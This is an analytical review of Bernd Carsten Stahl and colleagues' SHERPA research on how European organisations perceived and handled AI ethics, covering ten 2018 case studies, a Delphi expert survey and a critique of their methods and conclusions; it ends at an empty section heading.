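# Bernd Carsten Stahl's empirical studies of how organisations handle AI ethics

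## How Stahl and his colleagues studied ten organisations

Bernd Carsten Stahl researches technology ethics and worked at De Montfort University in Leicester, England, and later at the University of Nottingham. From around 2018 to 2021 he coordinated SHERPA, an EU-funded research project on the ethical and human rights problems of artificial intelligence (AI). The core of his empirical work on AI is ten SHERPA case studies from 2018. He and his colleagues asked people at European organisations what ethical problems they saw in their own systems and what they were doing about them.

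AI ethics deals with what is right and wrong in building and using AI, such as whether a system treats people fairly and who answers for its mistakes. A 2019 review by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found 84 sets of ethics guidelines for AI. In *Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence*, Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2021) cite that figure and point out that little was known about what happened to the guidelines afterwards. Earlier empirical work mostly dealt with high-profile cases or used an example to illustrate a point, and very little of it looked at how ordinary organisations understood and handled ethical issues.

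SHERPA's researchers often wrote of smart information systems, which combine AI with the analysis of large data sets. Macnish, Ryan and Stahl chose the term in the project's methods paper, *Understanding Ethics and Human Rights in Smart Information Systems* (2018), because "AI" has no agreed definition and because they were interested in technology as organisations use it, whatever the underlying algorithm. The choice also narrowed the study towards machine learning (programs that find patterns in data) and away from questions about conscious or superintelligent machines. A mitigation measure is any step to prevent or reduce an ethical problem, from encryption to legislation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how organisations may collect and use personal data.

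The researchers accepted as an ethical problem whatever the literature or their interviewees treated as one, rather than starting from a philosophical theory of ethics.

### From sixteen fields to ten cases

The team's main research question was how organisations perceive and deal with ethical concerns about smart information systems. In their research plan, they also wrote that they expected some companies to look for ethical problems and handle them well, some to look and handle them badly, some to look and find none, and some not to look at all. They wanted evidence of all four. It is hard to see how they could have got it for the companies that never look, which have little reason to give a researcher an hour. Ryan, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) restated the expectation two years later in *The Ethical Balance of Using Smart Information Systems*, but left those companies out.

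The University of Twente in the Netherlands led the case studies and began work in March 2018. In brainstorming sessions, its team considered sorting possible cases by technical design, type of user or field of application, and settled mainly on field of application. They listed 16 fields, which they called social domains, and reviewed the literature on the ethical problems of each. They also wrote a sample case about the AI company Google DeepMind and the Royal Free Trust, a London hospital trust, to show the other partners what a finished case might look like.

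The choice of fields then depended largely on the partners' expertise and contacts, and ten became case studies. The team moved healthcare, education, transport, law enforcement and defence into a separate exercise on scenarios of future technology. It dropped banking because it could not find a willing participant. A social media organisation agreed to take part and then withdrew. As a result, the interviews do not cover policing, hospital care or lending, all common topics in the AI ethics literature.

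Each case was assigned to one partner, but all partners used a shared protocol. It contained five questions to answer from documents, 24 interview questions and a checklist of 17 possible ethical issues. Most of the interview questions concern the system, its data and its effects on people. Only one is directly about whether the organisation has policies governing the system's use, and the last six repeat earlier ones. Stahl and colleagues mention further questions on approaches to responsibility, including gender equality, but these do not appear in the list that Macnish and colleagues published. So if an interviewee never mentioned a practice such as risk management, the organisation may not have had it, or the interviewer may not have asked about it.

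Stahl and colleagues report collecting the data between June and December 2018. They held interviews of 30 to 90 minutes in English, in person or over Skype, and also used the organisations' websites and publications. Macnish and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the interviewing was uneven. Authors with little or no social science background carried out six of the ten cases. Some of them kept to the exact wording of the protocol while others let the conversation develop more freely, and some interviewed as many as three people at once. The team sent each draft to the interviewees to check, but most never replied.

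The researchers did the analysis in NVivo, a program for attaching labels, or codes, to passages of text so that everything said about a topic such as transparency can be read together. The starting codes came from the literature review, and each author could add more. At a workshop in October 2018, the team coded transcripts side by side and agreed on how to use the codes. Two academics at Twente then reviewed every case, and a further quality check followed in January 2019. After that, the team began the cross-case analysis, comparing the cases to find shared themes.

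This procedure calls for some caution, partly because codes taken from the literature make it easier to find what the literature already contains, even when researchers can add new ones. Another reason is that the same people collected the material and sorted it into themes. Stahl and his colleagues consider that closeness a strength, which is fair in interpretive research, but they report no measure of agreement between coders.

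The ten cases were these, with the interviewees' roles as Ryan, Antoniou and colleagues (2021), in *Research and Practice of AI Ethics*, a companion paper, list them:

| Case | Domain | Country | Organisation | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS01 | Employee monitoring and administration | Cyprus | Software company using connected devices | Two members of the software and interaction design team |
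| CS02 | Government | Netherlands | Municipality | One project owner |
| CS03 | Agriculture | Germany | Large agribusiness | Government affairs manager; head of agronomy for digital farming; sustainability assessor |
| CS04 | Sustainable development | Netherlands, Denmark, Germany, Finland | Two municipalities, a public organisation and a telecommunications company | Chief technology officer for innovation; member of a solutions lab; head of innovation; chief digital officer |
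| CS05 | Science | United Kingdom | Large research project | Biotechnologist; data scientist; ethicist |
| CS06 | Insurance | Germany | Health insurance organisations | Lawyer; compliance officer |
| CS07 | Energy and utilities | Netherlands | National energy company | Two industry experts |
| CS08 | Communications, media and entertainment | Finland | Cybersecurity department of a multinational telecommunications company | Four senior security researchers |
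| CS09 | Retail and wholesale trade | Finland | National telecommunications company | One lead for AI in customer relations |
| CS10 | Manufacturing and natural resources | Austria | Company predicting supply-chain risks | Chief executive; marketing officer |

The papers on the results keep the organisations anonymous, but the methods paper identifies CS03 as the chemical company BASF and CS07 as the Dutch network operator Liander.

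### How many people the team interviewed

The published accounts contradict each other on how many people were interviewed. Stahl and colleagues report 42 interviewees, with at least two for every case, one with technical expertise and the other with managerial or organisational expertise. Ryan and colleagues report 22 interviews in 13 organisations and list only one interviewee each for cases CS02 and CS09. The roles in their list add up to 24 people.

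The footnotes to *Research and Practice of AI Ethics* do not resolve the conflict. One explains only the number of organisations: a single body belongs to both CS02 and CS04, and CS06 covers two insurance organisations. In another, the researchers say they wanted both technical experts and experts on policy or ethics in each case, but often could not get them. They report that CS06 and CS07 included nobody with a specific technical background, while CS01, CS08 and CS09 included only technologists, which does not fit the claim of one technical and one managerial interviewee per case. The public record of the project's own report, Macnish, Ryan and colleagues (2019), *D1.1 Case studies*, does not resolve the conflict either, because it gives no interview count.

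Still, more evidence supports the smaller number. *Artificial intelligence for human flourishing* (Stahl, Andreou and colleagues, 2020) also reports 22 interviewees for the same ten cases. The protocol allowed a case to rest on one person who knew both the technical and the ethical side, and Macnish and colleagues regret that they ran out of time for more interviews. Joint interviews could account for 24 people in 22 sittings. The 42 could plausibly be a typing error for 24, with the digits swapped, but that is a guess and would not explain the claim of at least two people per case.

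Neither number is large enough to support percentages, so the discrepancy makes little difference to the broad themes, but it matters more for individual cases. For example, the study's interview findings on the Dutch municipality in CS02 seem to come from one project owner.

### What such interviews can and cannot show

Stahl and his colleagues used interpretive case studies, which seek to understand how people in an organisation make sense of an issue, not to estimate how common something is. The method suits their question because a researcher can learn from a long conversation with a compliance officer or a data scientist which problems come to mind, what the person means by them, what the organisation says it does, and where ethical aims conflict with cost or law. Studying ten different organisations also makes it less likely that a theme is peculiar to one of them.

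The ten cases cannot show how common a concern is among European organisations. Trust came up in seven of them, but Ryan and colleagues say that no case represents its industry. The interviews also cannot show change over time, because the team did not return later to repeat them. Nor can they show whether measures such as encryption and ethics reviews worked. The researchers heard about these measures from people inside the organisations and read what those organisations had published, but they did not measure the effects on the employees, customers or citizens concerned.

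Self-selection is probably the most serious limit. Stahl and colleagues concede that they may have reached only organisations and individuals who were already interested in the topic and ahead of others, and the refusals and withdrawals add to that worry. Self-selection could by itself explain their conclusion that organisations were highly aware of AI ethics. It does not so easily explain their other main conclusion, that the organisations used only a small part of the available measures, because one would expect keen volunteers to do more than the average organisation.

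The organisations were in seven countries that then belonged to the EU, and all therefore worked under the GDPR, which had applied for only about a month when the fieldwork began. Several interviewees said the regulation had raised awareness of privacy or strengthened the case for it, so the prominence of data protection in the results partly reflects the study's timing. Stahl and his colleagues call for similar studies outside Europe.

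Some of the gap between principles and practice in this study is due to timing. Stahl and colleagues compare their findings with a catalogue of proposals that includes ethics guidelines that an EU expert group issued in 2019 and a European Commission white paper from 2020. Nobody interviewed in 2018 could have been following the white paper.

The interviews also took place about four years before ChatGPT brought generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, into ordinary offices. The systems in the ten cases were mostly older kinds, such as dashboards, predictive models and rule-based analysis of customer or network data. Ryan and colleagues describe the technology in one case, CS07, as "No AI and limited Big Data usage", with a focus on smart meters, yet Stahl and colleagues present all ten as organisations using AI. CS07 can still provide evidence about how organisations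 handle personal data, but not about how they deal with the ethics of AI.

### One set of interviews, several papers

Most of the publications from this research draw on the same conversations, though they can look like separate studies that agree. The team first published the ten cases one by one in the *ORBIT Journal*. For instance, Ryan and Gregory (2019) cover the four organisations of CS04 in *Ethics of Using Smart City AI and Big Data*. The 2019 project report collects all ten cases.

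The comparative papers followed. In 2020, Ryan and colleagues used six of the cases to examine whether smart information systems help or hinder the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a set of 17 aims for 2030 such as ending hunger and making cities liveable. They report 13 interviews, and their table lists 15 people. In the human flourishing paper, Stahl and colleagues drew on all ten cases, five scenarios and separate analyses of ethics, human rights and security to propose a way of classifying ethical issues. They state that they did not re-analyse the underlying studies. The companion paper and the *AI & Society* paper appeared in 2021. The first concentrates on the problems people named, and the second on the measures their organisations took.

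It is proper for several papers to draw on the same large body of interviews, and these papers address different questions. But they share interviewees, coding and several authors, so when two of them report that privacy came up everywhere, the second does not independently confirm the first. Any mistake in the sampling or coding would affect them all. Independent support has to come from other people's answers, some of which SHERPA also gathered. In *Report of Interview Analysis*, Iordanou, Christodoulou and Antoniou (2020) describe 35 further interviews with people from industry, universities, policy and civil society. Of these, 21 were open-ended conversations about ethical issues, and the rest were about the project's own proposals. These interviews belong to a separate round of research and do not explain the missing interviewees in the ten cases.

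## Ethical problems named by interviewees and by surveyed experts

*Research and Practice of AI Ethics* lists 26 ethical issues from the ten cases and reports how many cases each came up in. Only privacy came up in all ten, while trust came up in seven and responsibility in five.

The researchers then sorted the issues into six clusters by discussion among themselves, and they readily admit that other groupings would have served as well. They place 17 of the 26 by name:

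| Cluster | Issues placed in it | Example from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Control of data | Privacy, security, informed consent | Some people's data may have been shared without their knowledge (CS05) |
| Reliability of data | Accuracy of data, accuracy of algorithms | Too few records of a rare disease for a system to learn from (CS05) |
| Justice | Power asymmetries, justice, discrimination, bias | Farmers have less power than the company that analyses their data (CS03) |
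| Economic issues | Economic concerns, sustainability, employment | A city wanted value for citizens and its commercial partner wanted profit (CS04) |
| Role of organisations | Trust, responsibility | Fake mobile phone masts could undermine trust in the network (CS09) |
| Human freedoms | Autonomy, freedom, human rights | Data that predicts unrest could help someone suppress it (CS10) |

The coding started from the literature, so some overlap with it is expected. *Report on Ethical Tensions and Social Impacts* (Ryan, Brey and colleagues, 2019) lists 24 issues that the project found in the literature, and each of the 17 issues in the table has a close counterpart among them. The report came out after the fieldwork, so the fieldwork may also have influenced its list.

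Interviewees talked more about trust, power and access to the technology than the researchers had expected from their reading, and less about employment, autonomy and criminal use. The comparison is rough because the literature review was unstructured and nobody counted how often each issue appeared in it. The interviewees' jobs also matter, because software designers, managers and compliance officers probably had less reason to worry about automation than the staff whose work the systems might take over.

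The number of cases also does not show how worried anyone was. Some interviewees in CS04 said that privacy was not an issue because their data contained no personal information, and those in CS02 and CS08 thought they had it under control. One scientist in CS05 was more concerned that privacy rules hindered research. A common view was that people who consent to the use of their data give up some of their right to privacy. The researchers worry that organisations may be falsely reassured by the GDPR without knowing its details, for example that consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data.

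### Consent and responsibility in the insurance case

The health insurance case, CS06, shows how much can depend on whose consent an organisation asks for. It covers two German organisations, a private health insurer and a business intelligence centre that analyses data for such insurers. In the original report on the case, *Insurance, Smart Information Systems and Ethics*, Kancevičienė (2019) writes that the insurer has more than two million members and uses smart technology to identify fraudulent claims.

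The evidence from the insurer is thin. The interviewee, the head of operating services, was responsible for underwriting, contracts and claims but had little to do with the systems themselves. The telephone interview lasted 22 minutes, less than the half-hour minimum given in the later papers. The interviewee's job title also does not obviously match that of the lawyer or the compliance officer listed for CS06.

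To detect fraud, the system used people's data without their informed consent. The interviewees pointed out that national and EU law allowed this. One of them said that the organisation sought consent for every new use of the data, but from the insurance company, which it regarded as the owner, rather than from the people the data described. This organisation was presumably the business intelligence centre, since it sought consent from the insurer. It also said that it was responsible only to the organisation that supplied the data.

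According to *Research and Practice of AI Ethics*, the health insurers trusted the system's decisions when they could give feedback on how their data was used. Staff at the two organisations understood what the data was for, but the public did not. Consent, responsibility and feedback were therefore handled between companies, and a policyholder whose claim the system wrongly marked as suspicious had no part in them. Kancevičienė notes that a characteristic may correlate with suspicion of fraud without any causal connection to it, and that using the characteristic could then be discriminatory.

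An interviewee in CS06 was also unusually direct about jobs, saying that the system, which was meant to reduce flaws in personal judgement, would reduce the number of people needed to work on fraud cases. The interviewee did not say whether those people would be retrained or lose their jobs. Kancevičienė cites a survey in which insurance managers expected AI to be able to automate an average of 18 per cent of jobs by 2025.

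By contrast, one municipality in CS04 used chatbots to relieve its customer service staff of simpler work and had clear policies to protect their jobs. The agricultural company in CS03 also said that its system complemented human experts, but the reason it gave was that the technology was not yet good enough to replace them. That is a much weaker assurance, and the interviewees did not say what would happen once the technology improved.

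### Why long-term questions hardly came up

The researchers also sorted the issues by how long they would take to address. Short-term issues, such as data protection, reliability and biased algorithms, are those that people can reasonably expect to resolve in systems already in use or under development. Medium-term issues, such as unemployment, surveillance and the concentration of power, arise when AI becomes part of larger social arrangements. Long-term issues concern the nature of humanity or reality, and include superintelligence (machines that far surpass human intelligence) and whether a machine could have moral status.

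This classification sorts problems by how long they would take to remedy, not by how soon they cause harm. A person can lose a job to automation this year even though unemployment counts as medium-term. The categories also overlap, with privacy, transparency and discrimination each appearing in both of the first two. The researchers offer the scheme only as a rough guide.

Stahl and his colleagues report that interviewees paid most attention to short-term issues, less to medium-term ones and hardly any to long-term ones. The lack of attention to long-term issues is clear, but the difference between short-term and medium-term issues is less so, because trust and power differences, which the researchers class as medium-term, both came up more than they had expected.

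Their main explanation is that an organisation can influence the security of its own data but can do very little about superintelligence. This is plausible but incomplete, because one organisation can also do little about unemployment or global inequality, which interviewees did mention.

A further explanation is that the organisations used narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, which gave interviewees little reason to bring up machine consciousness or superintelligence. *Ethical Issues of AI* (Stahl, 2021) connects these topics mainly with artificial general intelligence, which would match human reasoning in all areas and which none of the organisations had. The original case reports support this and suggest that some of the organisations were not even using narrow AI. The energy company in CS07 used no AI, and *The Internet of Things and Ethics* (Antoniou and Andreou, 2019)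 reports that the employee-monitoring system in CS01 had no AI-based algorithms at that stage of its development.

The team's methods may also have contributed. SHERPA defined its subject to steer away from conscious machines. Its list of 24 issues from the literature has no heading for conscious machines or superintelligence, and interviewers who worked from that literature were unlikely to raise the subject. Stahl also suspects that some experts avoid it for fear of seeming unserious.

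These findings all describe the systems of 2018. In 2021 Stahl called progress towards general intelligence "exceedingly slow" and did not expect general intelligence to arrive in the coming decades. AI has since advanced much faster than he anticipated, and many organisations now use general-purpose models, so their staff might answer quite differently today.

### What experts named when asked an open question

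SHERPA also ran a Delphi study, a survey of experts in several rounds in which later questions build on earlier answers. The first round ran from late 2019 to January 2020 and had five open questions, one of which asked experts to name the three most important ethical or human rights issues raised by AI or big data.

Stahl reports that the team invited 250 experts, of whom 93 engaged with the survey and 41 gave usable responses. *Delphi Study Report* (Santiago, Stahl and colleagues, 2020), the project's own account, also gives 41 usable responses, but says 231 experts were invited and 100 began the survey. The experts included policymakers, technologists, business people, academics and members of civil society groups, and most of those invited were European.

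Respondents named lack of transparency most often, with 19 mentions. Privacy and bias had 17 each, loss of human decision-making 12, and control and misuse of data 10. Only three respondents named the disappearance of jobs, and two named the "awakening" of AI, the team's label for concerns that include machine consciousness and superintelligence.

Very few of the surveyed experts named superintelligence either, although they were not describing a system of their own and nobody had given them a list of topics. So the organisations' technology and lack of influence cannot be the only reasons why interviewees in the cases did not mention it. However, the experts were asked for only three issues, and some may well have had superintelligence in mind as a fourth.

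### What the list of 39 issues hides

The team combined these answers with the findings from the cases to make a list of 39 issues, including privacy, bias, job losses, military use, environmental damage and the "awakening" of AI. Stahl describes the list as coming from these two sources, while Santiago and colleagues say the team also used other interviews and an online survey.

The list does not show who raised each problem or how often. It treats privacy, which came up in every case and which 17 experts named, the same as physical harm, which one expert named. The "awakening" of AI came from the Delphi respondents, and Stahl says in the same chapter that organisations did not engage with it, but a reader of the list alone could easily take it for a worry of companies and city governments.

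Merging the issues from the cases with those from the experts also hides differences of emphasis. Trust came up often in the cases but had no heading of its own in the experts' answers. Loss of human decision-making was one of the experts' main concerns, whereas the related issue of autonomy came up less in the cases than the researchers had expected. The two sets of figures are only roughly comparable, because one counts cases and the other counts people who could name only three issues. Some of the experts also worked in business, so the comparison doesn't fully separate theory from practice.

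Even the number 39 is a little too high, because the team gave respondents identical definitions of "power relations" and "power asymmetries". *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) prints the definitions.

### How the experts rated issues and remedies

In the second round, from March to June 2020, 26 respondents rated each issue from 1 to 5 on reach (how many people it affects), significance (how strongly it affects them) and attention (how likely it is to cause public debate). The overall score was the average of the three. Misuse of personal data scored highest (4.05), followed by lack of privacy (3.96) and lack of access to and freedom of information (3.85), a category that included fake news. Bias and harm to democracy both scored 3.80.

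Stahl and colleagues warn that many of the gaps are too small to support an exact ranking. Another weakness is that the average includes public attention, so a serious problem loses points if the public ignores it. Conversely, the "awakening" of AI came last on both reach and significance but fourth on attention, and so finished above four other issues.

Prompting also made a difference. Nobody named environmental damage in the first round, but it scored above 3.5 once it was on the list. The disappearance of jobs was mentioned only three times in the first round, but it got the highest score for attention. It is therefore risky to assume that interviewees thought a subject unimportant because they did not mention it.

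The same respondents also rated 52 mitigation measures for desirability, feasibility and probability. The 15 with the highest averages went forward to a final round in September and October 2020, in which 43 respondents each chose up to three measures for immediate action. Sixteen chose methods for systematically testing AI systems, 13 chose frameworks, guidelines and toolkits for managing projects, and 10 chose dialogue with stakeholders.

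No regulatory measure reached the final 15, although regulation had been the most common suggestion in the first round. Stahl and colleagues found this surprising, but the scoring partly explains it. Regulatory measures had the lowest average score for desirability, at 3.70. Four of them, including better enforcement of human rights law, scored at least 4 for desirability but were pulled down by lower scores for feasibility and probability. Ethical codes of conduct ranked 22nd of 26 for desirability in their category but reached the final 15 because respondents thought them feasible and likely. Santiago and colleagues concede that the results lean towards the "least common denominator", and SHERPA later recommended stronger EU regulation despite them.

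The experts did not reach the consensus the researchers had hoped for. Stahl and colleagues suggest that "AI" is too broad to support clear priorities, and that the issues and remedies depend too much on one another for anyone to rank them separately. They may be right, but the study is weak evidence for this explanation. A Delphi study is supposed to let the same experts reconsider their views after seeing other people's answers. At least 17 of the 43 people in the last round had not given a usable response in the second round, and because all responses were anonymous, the team could not tell whether anyone had changed their mind.

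## What the organisations did and how far it fell short of the guidance

In *Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence*, Stahl and colleagues compiled a catalogue of measures that academics, governments and industry bodies had proposed. They compared the interviewees' accounts with it to judge how the organisations in the ten cases responded to ethical problems. The catalogue covers only the most widely discussed proposals. An earlier review they cite had counted 106 proposals.

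### The catalogue of recommended measures

| Level | Examples | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Laws on data protection, liability, intellectual property and human rights; policies on open data, energy use, tax and welfare; new or existing regulators | Governments and parliaments |
| Guidance | Ethics frameworks, professional codes, technical standards and certification, design methods, practical toolkits | Professional and standards bodies, which write it, and the developers and companies that apply it |
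| Corporate governance | Data governance, risk management, impact assessments, corporate social responsibility, human rights commitments | The organisations themselves |

Data governance means an organisation's rules about who may decide what happens to its data. Corporate social responsibility covers a company's voluntary commitments to the public good. An impact assessment is a study of whom a system might harm and how, ideally done before the system goes into use.

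The levels depend on each other. For example, the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when a use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. A company can make that assessment part of its ordinary risk management and take the questions for it from a published toolkit. The company might not bother if the law didn't require it, but without the toolkit and the internal routine, it might do little more than fill in a form and file it away.

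### What interviewees said their organisations did

The researchers sorted the measures from the cases into five groups: organisational awareness and reflection, technical approaches, human oversight, ethics training and education, and balancing competing goods. They agreed on the groups through discussion and do not claim this is the only way to sort the measures.

Measures for awareness and reflection included ethics review boards, codes of ethics and talks with people a system might affect. The most concrete of these measures was collecting less data. Interviewees in CS02 and CS04 said they did not want personal data at all, and those in CS04 and CS09 tried to collect as little of it as possible. Many interviewees also considered technical robustness one of the main ways to keep their systems ethical. Robustness helps only up to a point, since a robust system can still reliably produce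 unfair results.

The technical measures were more specific. CS01, CS03 and CS05 used encryption, and CS02 kept data in government-supported secure storage. CS03 hired outside testers to look for weaknesses in its systems. CS08, the cybersecurity department, held regular hackathons and sent its staff fake phishing emails to see who would fall for them.

CS02 and CS04 also used k-anonymity, a way of releasing data about people so that nobody's record stands out. In this invented example, a city publishes data about six residents who used its advice services, replacing exact ages with age bands and shortening the postcodes:

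| Real age | Real postcode | Published age | Published postcode | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1011 | 30–39 | 101* | Housing advice |
| 34 | 1012 | 30–39 | 101* | Debt advice |
| 38 | 1015 | 30–39 | 101* | Childcare advice |
| 52 | 1071 | 50–59 | 107* | Debt advice |
| 55 | 1073 | 50–59 | 107* | Debt advice |
| 57 | 1078 | 50–59 | 107* | Debt advice |

Anyone who knows that a neighbour is 34 and lives in postcode 1012 can use the real ages and postcodes to find the neighbour's row and learn about the debt advice. In the published columns, three rows match the neighbour, and each lists a different service. Every published combination of age and postcode belongs to at least three people, so the data are k-anonymous with k equal to 3. A higher k hides people better but makes the data less useful.

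The last three rows show a weakness of k-anonymity. All three people in their fifties used debt advice, so someone who knows that a 55-year-old from postcode 1073 is in the data learns that this person used it, even without knowing which row is theirs. How much protection k-anonymity gave in CS02 and CS04 therefore depends on the value of k and on the data, and Stahl and colleagues report neither.

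CS01 and CS04 anonymised or pseudonymised their data. Nobody can trace anonymised data back to a person, but pseudonymised data can be traced with difficulty, for instance when a company replaces employees' names with numbers and keeps the list that links them. The GDPR still treats the data as personal for a company that holds such a list, but it does not apply to truly anonymous data. *Research and Practice of AI Ethics* reports that CS01 confused the two methods. That is a serious mistake for a company whose product monitors employees, because the company could promise staff an anonymity they do not have or think that data protection law no longer applies. It also makes it hard to know which method CS01 actually used.

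Some organisations relied on technical solutions to protect privacy, but CS05 and CS08, which had the most technical expertise, were more cautious about them. Their caution deserves some weight, since they presumably knew best how such protections fail.

In the human oversight group, an interviewee in CS03 said that "AI cannot replace agronomists but can support them", and one in CS09 asked whether people can trust an algorithm as they would trust a person. Interviewees thought that unfair decisions and secrecy about how decisions were made could cause mistrust, whether the decisions were made by people or by machines. They proposed human oversight and clear procedures for when something goes wrong.

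When organisations balanced competing goods, they were mostly deciding how open to be. Interviewees in CS04 saw citizens' control over their own data as a way to protect privacy, but citizens need to know what happens to their data to have that control. An interviewee in CS09 worried that people who understood an algorithm too well might "game the system", and private companies also wanted to protect their intellectual property. One compromise, from CS10, is for a company to keep the details of its processes private but publish its code of conduct and general principles.

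### The company that predicted unrest

CS10 was an Austrian start-up that searched social media around the world for signs of strikes, protests and political upheaval that might delay deliveries. Its searches included posts in languages its Western customers often could not read. Jiya based the original account of the case, *Ethical Implications of Predictive Risk Intelligence* (2019), on two interviews and a review of documents.

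A warning that dockworkers are about to strike lets an importer send its goods through another port. It also gives the dockworkers' employer time to prepare against the strike, and a government could use similar information to suppress a protest. Grill points out in *Risky Complaints* that supply-chain tools that provide such warnings treat strikes and protests as risks to companies. These tools have become more attractive because new laws in the EU and elsewhere require companies to watch for human rights abuses. The information could therefore help protect workers or be used against them, depending on who buys it.

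The company called its answer to such problems Responsible Data Science. SHERPA's *How Social Media Data is Used to Predict Risk*, which leaves the start-up unnamed but closely matches CS10, describes three parts. Independent experts sat on an ethics committee, the company wrote a code of ethics into its contracts with clients, and it held discussions with representatives of employers and workers. The contracts are the most promising part, because a client that signs one accepts an obligation that reading a code on a website would not create.

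The company also said that it would not give "full exclusivity on generated social unrest event data to any single party" unless exclusive use would reduce the risk of someone suppressing the unrest or would protect human rights. This sensibly guards against a buyer who wants to know about a protest first. But it limits only exclusive sales, so as worded, the company could still sell the same data to several employers who all wanted to anticipate unrest among their workers.

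Accounts differ on where these commitments came from. *Research and Practice of AI Ethics* traces them to regulation and funding, since the company had to incorporate human rights to receive public money from the Austrian government. SHERPA instead describes a company that understood from the start that its success depended on handling ethical problems well. Both could be true, and a single case cannot show which mattered more. If the funding condition made the difference, companies without public funding have less reason to make similar commitments, and governments can use funding conditions to encourage them.

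Commercial incentives worked both for and against ethical practice. The interviewees said that the most profitable way to use AI often poses a challenge for companies in this business. However, according to SHERPA, the start-up's attention to ethics led it to a new type of customer, as it began developing services with labour unions. That is encouraging, but turning down a well-paying client would be a harder test, and the published accounts give no example of the company doing so.

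### What was largely missing

Overall, Stahl and colleagues found that the organisations knew about the ethical debate and were willing to take responsibility, but that their measures reflected "only a fraction" of those in the literature. The technical measures all concerned the control and protection of data, which the law already regulated.

Interviewees said little about risk management or data governance, and those in private companies said little about corporate social responsibility. They also said almost nothing about privacy as a human right, or about other human rights. CS10 was the clear exception.

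The absence of human rights matters because technical data protection does not cover all of them. An insurer could encrypt every record it holds and still use the records to discriminate. In their paper on human flourishing, Stahl and colleagues criticise the assumption that technical data protection is enough to secure privacy, which means different things in medicine, farming and the prediction of supply problems. They also list rights in European law that AI may affect, including freedom of expression and protection from discrimination, and note that people may be able to defend these rights in court.

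The organisations also did some things that the catalogue hardly covers. Ethics boards and discussions with outside groups were prominent in the interviews but not in the literature the researchers reviewed.

### Obstacles that interviewees described

Cost came up most directly in CS03, where the agricultural company expected its customers to reject a system that did not improve their economic efficiency, even if it was the more sustainable and ethical choice. The researchers see this as a serious challenge to AI ethics guidelines, because the people who would have to pay for following them may refuse. Interviewees at the telecommunications companies in CS08 and CS09 feared that competitors outside the EU, with more data and fewer legal limits, would build more effective systems.

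In CS04, a city's aim of benefiting citizens conflicted with its commercial partner's aim of making a profit. One interviewee said the company would have ended the project sooner if it had been able to decide, because the project was unprofitable. Another wanted such projects to be real collaborations in which the city was more than a customer buying a service.

Cities have reason to worry about depending on their suppliers. Ryan and Gregory note in their literature review that a few large technology companies dominate smart city projects, and that IBM ranked cities on how smart they were while selling them smart technology. CS02 suggested that public bodies should develop their own expertise if they cannot find a partnership that works for both sides. That would give a city more control, but the city would have to hire and keep specialists whom private companies also want.

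The third obstacle was that designers and developers rarely have training in ethics, although they make many of the decisions about which data to collect and how to use them. The technologists interviewed in CS01, CS08 and CS09 had no background in ethics. *Research and Practice of AI Ethics* reports that they were very aware of privacy but concentrated on technical issues and paid much less attention to ethical ones. Other employees in their organisations may have had some ethics training.

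### How far the comparison supports a gap

If an interviewee did not mention risk management or data governance, that is weak evidence that the organisation did without it, especially as the interviewers asked only one direct question about policies. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge this, suggesting that interviewees may not have connected such processes with AI ethics, or that measures such as anonymisation and penetration testing may have been part of data governance without anyone calling them that.

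The list of interviewees is another reason for caution. CS06 included a compliance officer, whose job is to make sure that an organisation follows its rules. One interviewee in CS03 worked on sustainability assessment, and the company wanted to be the first to build sustainability measures into AI for farming. That looks a good deal like corporate social responsibility, whether or not anyone used the term. Still, if a company had a risk management process and its staff did not think of it when asked about ethics, the process was probably not doing much for AI ethics.

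The catalogue also makes the gap look larger than it was because it includes policy measures that no company can take, such as passing a liability law or setting up a regulator. Even the municipalities in CS02 and CS04 could take them only within narrow limits, if at all. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that companies generally do not work on the policy level, but they keep these measures in the comparison. Some of the guidance, such as the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines, was also published too late for the interviews to reflect it.

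A fairer comparison would leave these out and include only what organisations could have used at the time. International standards for IT governance and risk management date from 2008 and 2009, and corporate social responsibility is decades older, yet interviewees hardly mentioned these measures. The objection therefore explains only part of the gap, and the rest is the part that organisations could most easily have closed themselves.

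An organisation that uses only some of the measures has not necessarily fallen short. Stahl and colleagues describe the catalogue as a set of options, and many of them overlap. A small company that does one thorough impact assessment may have little need for three more toolkits. To show a shortfall, the researchers would have had to work out which measures each organisation needed for its own system and check whether it had them, which they did not attempt.

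The organisations may have done less than the five groups imply. The training group consists mainly of reports that training was missing. The human oversight group consists partly of interviewees' proposals, and the group on balancing competing goods often describes a dilemma. Only the groups on awareness and technical measures consist mainly of steps that organisations had taken. An earlier summary by Ryan and colleagues, in the project's report on ethical tensions, has six headings instead of five, including "Ethics Training for Developers" and "Computer Science Training for End-Users", which read more like recommendations than findings about what organisations did.

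No one tested whether the steps worked, either. An organisation with a few effective measures could protect people better than one with many ineffective ones, so the number of measures does not show how well people are protected. The case studies support a modest claim about the gap between principles and practice. Interviewees talked readily about ethics and data protection but seldom connected AI ethics with the ordinary processes organisations use to manage other risks. It is unknown whether the people affected by their systems were worse off as a result.

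### Why responsibility has to be shared

Stahl and colleagues conclude that organisations already do a great deal about AI ethics but cannot deal with it alone. Some problems lie outside their expertise, and others build up from the actions of many organisations and become visible only across a whole society. If a thousand companies each automate a few jobs, for example, the result could be mass unemployment that no single company caused or could prevent. Policymakers, regulators and professional bodies therefore also have to take responsibility.

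Stahl later developed this idea by describing AI as an ecosystem in which companies, governments, researchers, professions and users depend on one another and none controls the whole. The comparison helps to explain why a measure that works in one place may fail in another. For instance, a professional code has little effect on a developer whose employer ignores it and whose profession cannot enforce it.

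When responsibility is shared, everyone can leave it to somebody else. One of the organisations in CS06 already thought it answered only to the company that supplied its data. Stahl and colleagues accept that someone still has to work out which problems belong to organisations and which to policymakers, professions or regulators. CS10 gives a small example of how this can be done. The Austrian government made attention to human rights a condition of funding, and the company had to decide what that meant for data about strikes and protests.

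## Evidence from inside research projects and from other researchers

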